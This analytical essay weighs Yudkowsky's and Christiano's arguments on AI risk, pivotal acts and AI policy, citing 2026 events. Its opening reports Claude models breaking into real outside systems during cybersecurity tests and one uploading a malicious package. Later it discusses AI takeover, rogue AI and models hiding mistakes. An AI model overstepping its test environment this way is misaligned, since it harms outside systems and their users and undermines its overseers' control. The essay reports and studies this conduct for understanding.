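AI systems useful for defence can already do damage. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

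The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

This supports Yudkowsky's point that useful and dangerous abilities come together, since a model that can find flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. But his danger premise is that useful AI could kill everyone, and nothing in these incidents came close to that. The models did harm, and their developer could study what had gone wrong. Christiano expects people to learn from survivable failures of this kind, although they would learn much less from models that hid their mistakes.

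Mathematics is even harder to reconcile with the danger premise. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought a system of very modest human intelligence, trained only on something like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and no such catastrophe has followed. However, he had treated mathematics as an unusually safe case, so this is weaker evidence about an AI that can do all of alignment research.

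### How long a head start lasts

The competition premise depends on how soon others catch up. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that models anyone can download trail the best ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Defenders with access to the best models therefore have roughly half a year to find and fix flaws before anyone can run an equally capable model without its developer's safeguards.

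This head start is close to the six months in Yudkowsky's sponge example. It is long enough to fix a lot of software but short for replacing old equipment in hospitals and power stations. It also doesn't protect against the leading model itself. If that model is misaligned, or someone steals it, the attacker has the best AI from the first day.

The evidence suggests that AI can be useful for alignment and defence before it can overpower humanity. AI systems in 2026 were at this stage, useful and sometimes harmful but not lethal to humanity. It is less clear whether AI at this stage can finish the work of alignment and defence, or whether developers will move on to more capable AI before finding out.

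A commenter on the critical review expects steady progress up to AI that can do research on its own, which could then advance to superintelligence within months if people let it. Plans to use such AI for defence would therefore depend on stopping before it becomes much more capable than people, which could be difficult. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that he expected AI to spend less than five years around the human level before somebody could make it powerful enough to destroy the world.

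Responding to the same review, Yudkowsky said that neither experiments on systems weak enough to be safe nor clever theory will solve alignment. He wants humanity to back off and make people more intelligent before it tries again.

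## Whether safety needs one decisive act

A company that built a safe AI would still be in danger from any competitor that built an unsafe one. Yudkowsky therefore thinks somebody must stop everyone else from building one, probably by using powerful AI. He calls this a "pivotal act". Christiano thinks this idea is misguided and that many smaller improvements could lower the risk.

### What Yudkowsky means by a pivotal act

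A pivotal act is one that prevents others, in the long term, from building AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky deliberately made his formal definition strict, requiring the act to make a large positive difference a billion years later. Neither curing cancer nor proving the Riemann hypothesis would qualify. He worries that researchers would otherwise stretch the term to cover whatever they already wanted to study. For instance, someone could call work on AI-caused unemployment pivotal by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile to each other, and hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI.

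Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run most AI. A powerful AI would release tiny machines that hunt down these chips around the world and melt them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't advocate this, and that it mildly overestimates the power a real pivotal act would need. He picked an unrealistic example because he expects any realistic one to shock people. When this one shocks them, he can explain that making such machines work safely in the open environment would be needlessly difficult, so nobody would choose it.

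A commenter proposed firing a nuclear weapon at every chip factory, which would be simpler and need no AI. Yudkowsky answered that this would be a big event but not a pivotal one, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories or found better algorithms that let them build AGI on the old chips. He said melting the GPUs would count as pivotal only if the machines also stopped people from networking new ones. The commenter replied that if AI were going to kill everyone within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give researchers 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment. This is a good reply and suits Christiano's view, because a delay can be very valuable even if it isn't decisive.

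Yudkowsky's argument that safety requires a pivotal act begins with the spread of the technology. He expects that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by weaker groups with less computing power. If the big developers all held back, they would only delay this, unless progress in both chips and software stopped completely worldwide. He doesn't expect them all to hold back, so he concludes that somebody has to stop the rest.

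Yudkowsky then argues that no AI weak enough to be safe could do this, or in his terms, that there is no "pivotal weak act". Using GPT-4 to improve public debate on Twitter, for example, wouldn't stop a rival laboratory. People who want to stop AI development face opponents of roughly equal ability, and if they could win without AI's help, they would already have done so. In his view, they therefore need the kind of powerful AI that he considers dangerous.

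Yudkowsky would accept using an AI to carry out the decisive act as long as its chance of killing more than a billion people was below 50%.

### Many smaller reductions in risk

Evidence could change the opponents' wishes, which the argument treats as fixed. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says that aligned AI could help with alignment research, use up free energy that misaligned AI might otherwise exploit, and demonstrate convincingly how dangerous misaligned AI is. If a demonstration persuaded governments to restrict AI, or companies to slow down, nobody would have to overpower them. The total risk could fall a lot without any single act being pivotal. Christiano also doubts that surviving worlds have a "plan" in the sense Yudkowsky is looking for.

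Suppose misaligned AI had a constant 10% chance each year of permanently disempowering humanity. The chance of avoiding this for ten years is the product of the chances of avoiding it each year, which is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

| Yearly risk | Survival after 10 years | Survival after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| Stays at 5% | 60% | 8% |
| Starts at 10% and halves every year | 81% | 81% |
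| Starts at 90% and halves every year | 3% | 3% |

If the risk starts at 10% and keeps halving, humanity probably survives, even though no single year's measures save it. Cutting the risk to 5% and leaving it there only postpones the disaster. Christiano's argument therefore requires continued improvements and a fairly low initial risk.

Yudkowsky can reject either assumption. If the first dangerous AI is almost certain to kill everyone, there is no time for gradual improvement, as the last row shows. The risk could also rise as other developers catch up. If six developers each had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster in the same year, the chance of at least one disaster would be 47%.

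We can use the same numbers to work out when a desperate gamble makes sense. Suppose a pivotal act had a 50% chance of killing everyone and otherwise ended the danger for good. It would be the better choice for anyone looking more than about seven years ahead if the yearly risk without it stayed at 10%, but a terrible choice if that risk started at 10% and halved every year.

### Power enough to stop everyone

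Christiano also objects to the power that a pivotal act would require. Many of Yudkowsky's examples involve an AI company gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough hard power to impose its will on everyone else, and then using it for something fairly limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano points out that the company could equally use this power to dictate a new world order, and that states would correctly see the company as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly and effectively governments would respond, and how hard it would be for a company to take over the world in secret.

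Yudkowsky has conceded part of this. When asked whether the nearest government would arrest the team that melted the GPUs and seize its AI, he said he didn't see how the world could realistically get into a position to carry out the act, even if alignment were solved. He called this a further "sociological problem" that he didn't know how to solve, though it looked much less impossible than alignment. He could more easily imagine Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, making an emergency pact with Singapore.

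Another commenter thought that larger states would be tempted to take the AI from Singapore. Yudkowsky replied that Singapore would be a less attractive target if it had an ally that could find and melt arbitrary objects. This might deter an attack once the AI was ready, but it would also give other states a strong reason to attack before then.

Christiano would rather rely on ordinary policy. He admits that restrictions this strong would be a historically unusual success, but he thinks they are much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is. Suppose, for illustration, that Yudkowsky gave humanity a 1% chance of survival and a treaty had a 5% chance of being adopted. Working for the treaty would improve on his odds if the time it bought led to survival in more than one case in five.

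### Whether a company should even plan one

Two months before Christiano's list appeared, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm. In his view, a company with this plan would have to hire people willing to sabotage its competitors. These employees would distrust outsiders and, as the company grew, each other. Competitors would hear of the plan from departing staff, fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, and race harder to build powerful AI first. If the company did build a powerful AI, it would be under pressure to use it before anyone could intervene.

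Critch wants humanity to be able to destroy hardware that is running a rogue AI, for example with electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan this. He expects that before these companies reach AGI, they will develop AI abilities that influential outsiders didn't believe were possible. The companies can show these abilities to the outsiders, who can then help to regulate the technology.

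Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "obviously impossible in real life". He challenged Critch to start with something much easier, a ban on gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Another reader said that people who favour pivotal acts are mostly just more pessimistic about persuading global institutions, and that calling something the United Nations' job does little good if nobody can get it to care.

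In June 2022 Critch proposed an alternative, which he calls a pivotal process, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. Several states and companies could each contribute part of a large change, so that no single actor imposed it on the others. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. One country might design the emitters while others install them on their own territory. Critch doesn't promise that a pivotal process would succeed, but thinks it would be safer and more practical than one company acting alone.

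Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he talks about burning GPUs to be frank that such measures are scary, whereas a vague plan can easily sound harmless. He has a point, because although dividing the work among many governments gives it more legitimacy, the emitters would still need extremely intrusive monitoring, and somebody would have to decide what to do about a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia. Consent still makes a difference, since nobody has to force the countries that join willingly.

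Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, welcomed the discussion of pivotal processes but thought that, if humanity is saved, there is only a 2 to 5% chance that one will be how. He objected more strongly to treating pivotal acts as shameful. He argued that even someone who saw just a 10% chance that a pivotal act would be necessary should want humanity to be ready for it. This is a good reason for researchers to study pivotal acts openly, but it doesn't resolve Critch's worry about an AI company adopting one as its plan.

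A critic of the whole concept of a decisive act compared AI to a nuclear power plant. Heroic firefighters might occasionally save a plant, but most of its safety comes from many layers of protection that keep small failures from spreading. Bensinger thought this argument was too general to settle the question, because AGI could be an exception to the usual rule about complex systems.

An engineer in the discussion raised a more practical difficulty. Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to attack Iran's nuclear programme, probably took two countries to build. Although it had one known target, it destroyed only about 10% of Iran's centrifuges. An attack on rival AI projects would have to reach all of them, including those whose computers aren't connected to the internet. Tiny machines would take even longer, since somebody would first have to build new factories and fix whatever went wrong. The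 engineer accepted that a hostile AI would face the same delays. If so, both the decisive act and an AI takeover would be slower than Yudkowsky suggests, leaving more time for ordinary defences.

### Whether governments will act

Readers of Christiano's list argued over what COVID implied about ordinary policy. One noted that early government responses ranged from highly incompetent in the United States to quite competent in Taiwan, so a bad response wasn't inevitable. Another replied that AI is a much harder problem, because governments had seen similar viruses before and a virus can't fight back intelligently. The first reader answered that AI may threaten states themselves, which COVID hardly did, and that the threat might make them act.

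Yudkowsky now hopes governments will act. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares urge an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, with international monitoring of advanced chips. His position has changed only in part. He had already said in 2022 that a complete worldwide halt would remove the time limit, and he still thinks somebody has to stop every developer. But a treaty doesn't require anyone to align a powerful AI first, and it is the kind of ordinary policy that Christiano had accused him of underrating.

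The attitude of AI companies has changed more. In 2022 Yudkowsky complained that some of the large developers were run by people who openly disdained talk of AGI safety. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and other major developers backed him. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White, 2026) linked this change to models that increasingly showed the potential to go rogue. This somewhat supports Christiano's hope that demonstrations of the danger will change minds. But the article also reported mixed reactions from policymakers, so the evidence seems to have been most persuasive to the people closest to it.

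In November, Amodei (2026) followed this with proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The government could block risky training. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0*. Amodei opposes a general pause.

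On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

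Governments have been less willing. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. On 19 November, President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such requirements make dangers easier to notice but don't force a developer to stop.

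Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will pursue this through its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. That could be too late. Christiano told Patel in November 2026 that, without a slowdown, there was a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also complains that political institutions move too slowly for AI, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

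None of these measures comes close to the halt Yudkowsky wants. Christiano's approach doesn't require any single measure to go that far, but it does depend on governments adopting some of them and then continuing to strengthen them. A rule that bound only American companies might not last, because a single 90-day wait could use up nearly half of the best models' lead in cybersecurity over models that anyone can download. Trump has said he doesn't mind guardrails as long as they don't leave the United States far behind China, so a longer wait is hard to imagine unless China accepts one too.
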